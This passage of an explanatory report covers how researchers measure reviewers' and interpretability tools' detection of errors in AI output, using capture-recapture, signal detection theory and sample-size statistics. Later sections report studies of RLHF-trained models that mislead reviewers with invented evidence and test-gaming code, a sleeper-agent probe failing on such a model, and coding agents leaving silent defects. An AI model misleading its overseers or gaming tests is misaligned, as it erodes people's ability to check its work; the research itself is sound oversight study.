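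Litvak says he spot-checked the planted errors but didn't verify all 100 by hand, and that he didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 of the planted errors. Nobody knows how many of its other comments were correct, since the original papers had problems of their own.

### Planted errors and a tool that reads activations

Planted errors are also a problem when testing interpretability tools, because the model didn't make them. Suppose a tool records activations while the model writes a discharge letter, and a pharmacist then changes a dose by hand. The activations come from when the model wrote the correct dose, so the tool can't detect the change.

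Researchers could feed the altered letter back into the model and record its activations. But the internal signs of an error may differ depending on whether the model produced the error or received it as input, so a tool might do well on one kind and badly on the other.

Researchers could also instruct the model to write a wrong dose. The model would then probably represent the dose as wrong, making the error much easier for a lie detector to catch than an honest mistake. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert bugs, because the results should be closer to a model's usual output. That could make the test more realistic for human reviewers without solving this problem for the tool. A study of an interpretability tool therefore needs at least some natural errors, even though these are hard to count.

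### Estimating how many natural errors there are

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate the number of errors. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 60% of all the fish. For errors, two experts take the place of the two catches.

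Suppose two doctors review the same batch of letters without conferring. The first finds 30 real errors, the second finds 24, and 18 errors appear on both lists.

| | Second doctor found it | Second doctor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor found it | 18 | 12 |
| First doctor missed it | 6 | Unknown |

Together they found 18 + 12 + 6 = 36 different errors. The aim is to estimate how many belong in the last cell.

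Of the 30 errors that the first doctor found, the second also found 18, or 60%. If she is just as likely to find an error that the first doctor missed, then she found about 60% of all the errors in the batch. Her 24 errors are 60% of 40, so the batch contains about 40 errors. The general formula is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where N is the estimated number of errors, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found, and m is the number that both found. Here it gives 30 × 24 / 18 = 40, which leaves about four errors that both doctors missed.

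The first doctor's detection rate is therefore 30 out of 40, or 75%. Dividing by only the 36 errors that anyone found would have given 83%, and the second doctor's rate would have been 67% instead of 60%. Dividing by the errors found always gives a rate at least as high as the true one, because it leaves out the errors that everyone missed.

### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that the second doctor is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first doctor found it, which is often false. Suppose the batch really contains 60 errors, but 20 of them involve a new drug interaction that neither doctor has heard of. The doctors still find 30 and 24 errors with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 40. This puts the first doctor's rate at 75% when it is really 50%, and no one could detect the mistake from these counts.

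This happens even without complete ignorance if some errors are harder than others for everyone. In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard bugs, two reviewers of equal ability would each find about 50, with 41 in common. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 bugs, when there are 100. Each reviewer's estimated rate is therefore 82% instead of the true 50%.

This is the same 82% as in the already-caught set because capture-recapture also tests each reviewer on errors that somebody else has caught. It estimates the first reviewer's rate as the share of the second reviewer's finds that the first also found. If those errors are easier to catch than the rest, the estimate is too high.

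Litvak knew the true number of errors, so his results give an idea of how strong shared blind spots can be. The eleven systems in his table each missed between 29 and 70 of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. One would expect no such errors in a set of 100, but there were seven. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, which explains some of the overlap. Doctors who trained at the same hospital from the same textbooks could also share blind spots.

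Litvak considered using detection rates to estimate how common each type of error is in real papers. If reviewers catch only 10% of the errors of some type, there are presumably about ten times as many as they find. He concluded that this probably wouldn't work yet, because reviewers catch none of the errors of some types, which leaves no count to scale up. Capture-recapture also can't estimate how many errors there are of a type that reviewers never catch.

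The estimate can also be too high. A surgeon and a pharmacist may look for different things, so they find fewer of the same errors than two similar reviewers would. Counting false alarms as real errors also raises the estimate. If four of the second doctor's 24 findings had been false alarms that the first doctor didn't share, the correct estimate would have been 30 × 20 / 18, or about 33 errors instead of 40.

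When experts have similar backgrounds, shared blind spots seem the bigger danger, so it is safest to treat the estimate as a rough minimum. A third reviewer with different training can help test it. If the formula gives about four errors missed by both doctors, and she finds ten such errors, the estimate was clearly too low.

### When the vetted answers are wrong

One way to avoid counting errors would be to use material that experts have already checked. AI developers have plenty of it in benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with official answers. People write the questions and answers, so mistakes in them aren't model errors. But those mistakes do show how far one can trust a reference standard just because experts have approved it.

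FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, had other experts verify each problem and then ordered second reviews of a random sample, which found errors that needed correcting in about one problem in 20. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, with 338 left in the set.

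If the later audit used the same definition of an error on the same problems, the second reviewers noticed only about one faulty problem in eight. Both conditions are uncertain, so this detection rate isn't reliable. But the estimate of one in 20 came from qualified people who had examined a random sample, and it was apparently far too low. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a digital agency's website, reports that models' scores rose across the board after the corrections, as one would expect if correct solutions had sometimes been marked wrong because of errors in the old answers.

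SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each with tests that check whether a solution works. Software developers screened the tasks before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that AI models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

That percentage applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it had chosen because they looked suspicious. The audit found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and doesn't show how many of the 362 it didn't audit have similar faults. Choosing suspicious items helps find mistakes efficiently, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

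Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult questions from specialists in many fields. Its organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers later commissioned a review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Neither figure covers the whole exam, and the difference between them shows that audits also need to be checked.

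Mistakes like these in a reference standard would distort the detection rate. Suppose the standard lists 40 errors, but four of the listed passages are correct. A doctor who catches 27 of the 36 real errors has a detection rate of 75%. If she rightly accepts the four correct passages, researchers will count them as misses and report 27 out of 40, or 68%.

### Settling the list

When the correct answers aren't certain in advance, a panel of experts has to decide which findings are real, a process called adjudication. The panel shouldn't include any of the reviewers, because they would be judging their own work. Its members also need more time and better sources than the reviewers had, or they will probably miss the same errors.

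The panel should judge the findings of every group together, without knowing who made them. Suppose unaided doctors report 36 errors, and doctors with an interpretability tool report ten that the first group didn't. If the panel accepts all 36 and eight of the ten, the list grows to 44, and everyone has to be scored against the new list. The rate for an unaided doctor who found 30 errors then falls from 83% to 68%. This is fair, since the eight added errors were in the letters all along. It would be unfair if the panel knew that the ten findings came from doctors with the tool and judged them more leniently or more suspiciously.

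A panel that judges only the errors reviewers report can remove false alarms, but it can't discover errors that no one reported. It is therefore worth having the panel also read a random sample of letters in full, including letters in which nobody found anything wrong. The number of additional errors it finds gives an estimate for the remaining letters. This takes a lot of expert time, and the panel may have blind spots of its own, but it is the only step in which anyone searches directly for errors that everyone else missed.

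Some fields offer stronger evidence than a panel's opinion. In mathematics, people can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A human still has to make sure that the Lean version states the right problem, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass the computer's check. Epoch AI assembled 68 mathematical problems in Lean, 50 of which already existed in a Google project. It had AI write the other 18 and warned that these might contain errors, since its staff aren't Lean experts.

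Researchers can test code for errors by running it. McAleese and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment, using competition problems that came with test suites. They sampled solutions from a model until they had pairs in which one passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution without running either one. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and critiques from an AI model didn't significantly improve it.

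The errors in this design are natural, because the model made them itself, and the tests identified the failing program even if every human reader would have passed it. This avoids the selection problem of the already-caught set, although the tests can be wrong, as they were in SWE-bench Verified. A failed test also doesn't show which line is at fault, so someone still has to find it if the study requires reviewers to locate or explain the error. Choosing between two programs, one of which must be wrong, is also easier than judging a single program that may be fine.

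Discharge letters fall between code and opinion because a program can check only some of their claims. It can compare the drugs and doses in a letter with the patient's prescriptions and flag a mismatch that three tired doctors would overlook. The hospital would still need the panel to decide whether "recovering well" is a fair summary of a difficult week on the ward.

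## How is the detection rate calculated, and how certain is it?

Once researchers have a list of the errors, they can sort each of a reviewer's judgments into one of four cells. The item judged may be a whole letter or a single sentence, and in the simplest case it either contains an error or doesn't.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Item contains an error | Hit | Miss |
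| Item is correct | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Three rates follow from the counts:

Detection rate = hits / (hits + misses)

False alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct acceptances)

Share of flags that are real = hits / (hits + false alarms)

The detection rate depends only on the faulty items and the false alarm rate only on the correct ones. If errors become rarer, the arithmetic changes neither, though people may read less carefully. The share of flags that are real does depend on prevalence. With p for the prevalence, H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, it equals

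pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Medical researchers call the detection rate "sensitivity", but psychologists use that word for a person's ability to tell two kinds of thing apart. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, a study of people reading mammograms, avoids the word for this reason.

### Catching more errors without being better at it

Suppose reviewer A catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items, while reviewer B catches 75% and wrongly flags 25%. The table shows what happens if each reads 2,000 discharge letters, of which 5% contain an error.

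| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 60 | 75 |
| False alarms, out of 1,900 correct letters | 190 | 475 |
| Letters flagged | 250 | 550 |
| Share of flags that are real | 24% | 14% |

B has the higher detection rate, but she raises 285 more false alarms to catch 15 more errors, or 19 for each extra error. That could be worthwhile if the errors are overdoses and a second look takes a minute. Overall accuracy doesn't show which reviewer is better, because A judges 88.5% of the letters correctly and B 75%, while someone who accepts every letter unread would get 95% right.

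If half the letters in a study contained errors, the share of flags that are real would also be much higher, at 86% for A and 75% for B, even though neither reviewer's skill had changed.

To compare the two reviewers fairly, researchers need separate measures of how well each tells faulty letters from correct ones and how readily each flags a letter. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, provides both. The standard reference is a 1966 book by Green and Swets, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

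In this theory, every item arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty items arouse more on average, but a clumsy correct sentence can seem more suspicious than a fluent wrong one. The reviewer flags everything above some threshold, called the criterion. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, she has to get better at telling faulty items from correct ones.

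In the standard model, suspicion follows one bell curve for correct items and another, of the same width, for faulty ones. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). A d′ of zero means that the reviewer can't tell faulty items from correct ones at all. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. The second measure, c, gives the position of the criterion. It is zero when the reviewer favours neither answer, positive when she leans towards accepting and negative when she leans towards flagging.

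For A, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, and for B it is 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.35. B catches more errors but is worse at telling flawed letters from correct ones. B's c is zero and A's is 0.51, so A needs stronger evidence to flag a letter. Under the model, if A lowered her criterion until she flagged 25% of correct letters, as B does, she would catch about 81% of the errors, compared with B's 75%.

Radiologists had the same problem decades ago. Stanislaw and Todorov describe Garland's 1949 address to the Radiological Society of North America, which noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Nobody understood why until researchers found that differing criteria were part of the reason. Radiologists then learned to screen all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

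### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses signal detection theory to find the threshold that brings the highest expected payoff for a person working without a decision aid. If costs are measured against a correct decision, the standard result is

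β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here β is a likelihood ratio. The reviewer should flag an item when the level of suspicion it raises is more than β times as likely for a faulty item as for a correct one.

At 5% prevalence, (1 − p) / p is 19. B's neutral criterion corresponds to a β of 1, which is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A's criterion corresponds to a β of about 2.2, which suits a hospital that considers a miss about nine times as bad. If that hospital decided misses were far worse, it could ask A to flag more instead of replacing her with B.

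A tool can raise the detection rate by moving the threshold, without improving anyone's discrimination. Suppose doctors catch 45% of errors with 5% false alarms unaided, and 60% with 10% false alarms when they use a probe. Detection has risen by 15 percentage points, but d′ has barely changed, from 1.52 to 1.53, so the hospital might have got the same result by telling its doctors to be more suspicious.

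In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a shift of this kind in AI reviewers. Five language models, with no human reviewers, accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The models could always see customer reviews that revealed the problem. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked each requirement, and the researchers varied how detailed this account was.

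When the customer reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, the models' accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most detailed one. They still caught nearly every error, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Their estimated sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.68, while their response criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had become more inclined to report errors, but no worse at detecting them. The drop in accuracy alone could have suggested that their judgment had got worse.

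That conclusion is plausible, but the d′ figures depend on very few misses. The models missed about four of 285 errors with no account and none with the detailed accounts. Had those four misses remained, the rise in false alarms would have lowered d′. The experiment was too easy to measure discrimination precisely, but it leaves little doubt that false alarms increased.

The formula also fails for perfect scores, because z(100%) is infinite and z(0%) is negative infinity. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare two common corrections. One, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the totals they are divided by, so 10 hits out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. Stanislaw and Todorov judge that it works reasonably well. Small studies will often need such a rule. For example, an expert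 with a 5% false alarm rate who reads 20 correct items has a 36% chance of raising no false alarms.

### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

The claim that A discriminates better than B depends on the two bell curves having the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption "particularly suspect", and it is doubtful for model errors. Some errors are obvious and others are very hard to notice, so suspicion probably varies more among faulty items than among correct ones. If it varies about 1.4 times as much, A and B could have the same ability and differ only in their thresholds.

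We can check this with confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts. If A rates 100 faulty and 100 correct letters on a four-point scale, each point on the scale can serve as a threshold.

| A's rating | Faulty letters | Correct letters | Detection rate if she flags this rating and above | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, surely wrong | 30 | 2 | 30% | 2% |
| 3, probably wrong | 30 | 8 | 60% | 10% |
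| 2, probably fine | 24 | 20 | 84% | 30% |
| 1, surely fine | 16 | 70 | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. A's curve passes through 60% detection at 10% false alarms and 84% at 30%. Even on a straight line between those points, she would catch about 78% of errors at B's false alarm rate of 25%, compared with B's 75%. With these ratings, A is therefore the better judge, whatever the widths of the underlying distributions.

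The area under the ROC curve summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the reviewer will rate a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Counting all 10,000 possible pairs in A's table gives 0.83. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this method, which amounts to joining the points with straight lines, generally gives too low a figure. Under the equal-width model,

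Area = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. This gives 0.86 for A and 0.83 for B.

A larger area under the curve doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the reader study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI help modestly increased this area for readers but didn't significantly change their diagnostic accuracy. The area covers many thresholds that nobody would use, but a hospital has to work with one. It therefore makes sense to collect both a verdict and a confidence rating for each item, as that study did.

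### Several errors in one output

An ROC analysis uses a single rating for each output, so it doesn't show whether a doctor rejected a letter for the right reason or how many of its errors she found. Radiologists have the same problem with scans that show several tumours, so they use free-response analysis, in which the reader marks as many suspicious places as she likes and rates her confidence in each.

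The detection rate is then the number of errors marked in the right place divided by the total number of errors. For false alarms, researchers can divide the number of wrong marks by the number of outputs. This average can exceed 1, since a reviewer may put five wrong marks in one letter. *Chapter 25 Empirical plots*, from an online textbook on the method, notes that the horizontal axis of the resulting plot has no fixed maximum. An alternative version avoids this by using the share of error-free outputs in which the reviewer marked anything.

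Outputs with many errors can dominate a rate calculated from the total number of errors. Suppose one letter contains six errors and four others contain one each. A doctor who finds all six in the first letter and nothing in the others has caught 60% of the errors, though she noticed problems in only one of the five letters. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* handles the equivalent problem by weighting the targets so that each patient's weights add up to 1. Weighting the errors in each letter the same way gives the doctor a rate of 20%. Both figures are correct, but a single bad letter can't dominate the weighted one. The weights can also reflect the severity of each error.

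The area under the alternative curve is interpreted much like the ordinary one. It is the chance that a reviewer gives a randomly chosen error a higher rating than her most confident wrong mark in a randomly chosen correct output. Unmarked errors and correct outputs with no marks both count as having the lowest possible rating. But an area of 0.5 no longer means guessing. *Chapter 28 Meanings of FROC figures of merit*, from the same textbook, gives the example of an expert radiologist who marks nothing and so gets exactly 0.5. Someone who marks sentences at random would usually do worse, because most of her marks would fall on correct text.

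Using the locations also makes a study better at detecting real differences. In one comparison in *Investigation of methods for analyzing location specific observer performance data* (2008), a free-response method had a 41% chance of detecting such a difference, compared with 24% for ordinary ROC analysis. To apply the method to text, researchers would have to specify in advance where a reviewer should mark an omission, perhaps in a box at the end of the letter.

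### Why a hundred judgments may be worth fifty

Any of these measures is only an estimate. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors, and every judgment is independent of the others, the standard error is

√(H(1 − H) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 50% to 70%.

Judgments in a review study are seldom independent, though. If ten doctors each judge ten errors, a very careful doctor contributes ten judgments that are all more likely to be hits. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is zero when two judgments by the same doctor are no more alike than two by different doctors. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, the design effect, for m judgments per person:

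Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten judgments per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 100 judgments carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. The confidence interval widens to between 47% and 73%. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that the doctors' individual detection rates vary with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

Judgments also cluster by item, because some errors are hard for everyone. In the earlier example, half the natural bugs are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A study that draws ten of these bugs at random may get seven easy ones or only three. The choice of bugs alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of nearly 13 percentage points, and recruiting a thousand more programmers won't reduce that. Using 100 bugs would reduce it to four points.

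A study can include many judgments but few independent tasks. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgments, but these covered only 19 tasks, and each model judged every version of a task three times. They therefore clustered the judgments by task. They estimated that labelling each customer review with its restaurant multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.67. The whole interval is below 1, so the labels clearly helped, but it is wide, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

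The same mistake is common when researchers score language models without human reviewers. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing such scores, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors that properly account for clustering can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. If the standard error triples, an estimate from 900 judgments is only as precise as one from 100 independent judgments.

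### What radiologists do about it

Radiologists test new imaging methods by having several readers interpret scans of many patients, so their data cluster in both ways at once. They use multi-reader multi-case analysis, which Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz developed in one form and Obuchowski and Rockette in another. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe a unified version based on this model:

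θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The score θᵢⱼ of reader j under condition i could be a detection rate or the area under an ROC curve. The overall average is μ, and τᵢ is the effect of the condition, which a study of a tool tries to measure. Rⱼ represents how good the reader is, and (τR)ᵢⱼ allows a tool to help some readers more than others. Random error is εᵢⱼ. The model allows these errors to be correlated because every reader sees the same cases, and an unusually hard set lowers everyone's score.

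Hillis and Schartz work through a study in which five radiologists used two kinds of MRI scan to look for tears in the aorta in 114 patients. The average area under the curve was 0.941 for one kind and 0.897 for the other. The confidence interval for the difference just included zero, so the study couldn't rule out that the two were equally good.

They then calculated how large a new study would have to be for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. With six readers it would need 170 patients, and with five it would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 patients wouldn't be enough, because three people are too few to show how much readers differ. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any conclusion about readers in general.

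A study needs fewer patients if its conclusions apply only to the readers who took part. With five readers, such a study needs 126 patients. That might be enough for a hospital that only wants to know whether a tool helps its own five doctors, but a developer who wants to sell the tool elsewhere needs the larger study.

Having the same people work under both conditions also helps, since comparing each reader with herself removes much of the variation between readers. Hillis and Schartz found that eight readers who interpreted 134 cases both ways had the same statistical power as 20 readers split into two groups of ten, each reading 135 cases one way. For language model output, this advantage depends on keeping reviewers from remembering the errors they saw the first time.

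### How many experts a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a tool raises the detection rate from 45% to 60%. They assign experts at random to two equal groups, one with the tool and one without. They want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none. If all judgments were independent, the number needed in each group would be

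n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.45, 0.60 and 0.525, this gives 3.89 / 0.0225, or about 173 judgments on faulty items per group.

If each expert judges ten errors and the correlation between judgments by the same expert is 0.1, the design effect of 1.9 raises the required sample to about 330 judgments per group, or 33 experts. *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* also starts with a normal approximation for individuals and then inflates the variance to account for clustering.

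An improvement from 55% to 60% is much harder to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. By the same method, detecting it takes about 1,534 independent judgments per group, or 292 experts with ten judgments each. Detecting the two-error improvement in the hospital example, from 58% to 60%, would take about 9,500 judgments per group even if all of them were independent.

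These totals depend heavily on the assumed correlation, as the table shows for experts who judge ten errors each.

| Correlation within an expert | Experts per group, 45% to 60% | Experts per group, 55% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 154 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 223 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 292 |
| 0.2 | 49 | 430 |

The value of 0.1 is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching at clinical sites. Both ranges are for people in the same group, but repeated judgments by one expert may well be more alike. A small pilot study would give a better figure.

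Giving each expert more work only modestly reduces the number of experts needed. With a correlation of 0.1, raising the load from ten errors to 50 per expert cuts the number needed to detect the larger improvement from 33 to 21 per group, and no load would bring it below 18.

The calculation also leaves out differences between errors. If both groups review the same ten errors, the difficulty of those errors affects both rates alike, but the tool may help with some errors more than others, so the result applies only to those ten. Giving different experts different errors from a large pool makes the result apply more broadly, and a multi-reader multi-case analysis can account for differences both between experts and between errors.

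The total of 330 also excludes correct items, which the study needs to measure false alarms. If 5% of letters contained an error, which is a realistic rate, an expert would have to read 200 letters to see ten errors, and the unaided group alone would read 6,600. Using a higher share of faulty letters would save a great deal of reading but may change how people review.

Hillis and Schartz advise researchers to report a confidence interval for the difference, not just whether it was statistically significant. With 33 experts per group, an observed improvement of five percentage points would have an interval from about −5 to +15, so the tool could be making the experts slightly worse or helping as much as its developers hoped.

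## How often do experts miss errors when they work unaided?

Researchers have measured what share of errors people catch in programming, reading comprehension, teaching and medicine. The rates range from 8% on one programming task to 94% for one senior radiologist. Many of the reviewers weren't domain experts, and some of the errors weren't in language model output, so a rate means little unless you know how it was measured.

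### Answers trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on people's judgments makes its errors harder to catch. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a "reward model" to predict people's judgments and then train the language model to get high scores from it. This training may reward wrong answers that sound convincing.

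Wen and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The models had seven billion parameters and are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

For reading comprehension, the reviewers were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each reviewer saw a long passage from the QuALITY dataset, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

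For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the code. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each kind of task. The errors occurred naturally, and the reference standard was fairly solid because several people had answered the reading questions without a time limit and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

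Wen and colleagues report misses, which they call false positives. The table also gives the detection rates that follow from them.

| Task | Misses before RLHF | Misses after RLHF | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, reward model based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
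| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Each comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change. The model hardly improved at the tasks. In the first reading test, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of all outputs after training, worse than chance.

The detection rates may be slightly too high. Reviewers gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything up to 50% as a rejection. A reviewer who had no idea and chose 50% for a wrong output therefore got credit for catching the error, though the pay scheme discouraged that choice.

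Wen and colleagues give no separate false alarm rate, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of how it changed. An extra miss adds one mistake and one approval, while an extra false alarm adds one mistake and removes one approval. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 per 100 outputs and mistakes by 14.4, so nearly all the additional mistakes were misses. In the first reading test, approvals rose by 6.0 and mistakes by 15.6, or about 10.8 more misses and 4.8 more false alarms. This assumes that the number of correct outputs stayed the same, which was nearly true. In both cases, reviewers had got worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, not just more willing to accept everything.

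The reviewers and students seem to have tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. The Upwork reviewers used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. But before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, while afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five tests. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the small helper functions that make an error easy to locate. On the reading task, it gave more consistent arguments and more believable made-up evidence for wrong answers. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of statistics the model had invented.

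The programming result depends partly on how Wen and colleagues trained the model. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the language model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This was a reasonable substitute, since students in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests, but it also rewarded code that passed the simple tests even if it failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct code instead, the model misled people far less often.

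### A probe that failed on the same model

Wen and colleagues also tried an interpretability tool on these errors, but didn't give it to the reviewers. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported in 2024 that a simple probe could detect the flawed programs of a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write bad code when a certain trigger appears in its instructions. The area under the probe's ROC curve was 99.3%.

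MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe from only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it is a helpful AI. They recorded the model's activations on each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. The probe scores a new program by how far the model's activations on it lie in that direction. Wen and colleagues replaced this probe with a small neural network and searched through many settings for the best version. The network worked on the sleeper agent, but on the RLHF-trained model even the best version did little better than guessing.

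The probe plausibly works on the sleeper agent because it detects a switch into a distinct internal state when the trigger appears. The RLHF-trained model has no trigger, and it may also represent its wrong program as a good one. In that case, its activations would contain no contradiction for the probe to detect, as with the model that has learned the wrong dose for a drug. Wen and colleagues tested only one family of probes, so another tool might do better.

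The students misjudged 46% of the trained model's programs, so they could have used help. The probe's near-perfect score on deliberate sabotage might have led someone to expect that it would help them.

### Silent defects from a coding agent

Since 2024, much programming has moved to agents, which plan a change, edit the files and report that the work is done. OpenAI's CriticGPT study predates this shift and did not report an exact human rate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible checks because of a defect in two others, and passed them despite a planted defect in the last two.

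The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. They moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied.

They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate rose with self-rated programming experience, from 17% for the six beginners to 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

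One task asked for code that adds up a member's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance instead of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases. The table shows how often they reached each stage.

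| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined something that the task made risky | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

The remaining two fixes came from participants who hadn't targeted a particular risk. Nearly everyone checked something, but many checks couldn't have revealed the defect. In five cases the wrong result was on the screen and the participant didn't recognise it. In four, the participant understood the problem but failed to fix it, so counting recognition as a catch would have given a somewhat higher rate.

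Participants rarely knew they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A hospital or software company therefore can't estimate how often its reviewers catch errors unaided by asking them how sure they are.

The rate also changed within a single session. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of this rise, but one participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", a suspicion people seldom have at work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This contrast is tentative because only six people were in the second situation.

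Participants could ask the agent to check its own work or write tests, and some did, so the overall 39% isn't strictly an unaided detection rate. The main results also don't include a false alarm rate, although the 72 tasks with correct code could have been used to measure how often people "fixed" something that worked.

### Wrong scores for teaching videos

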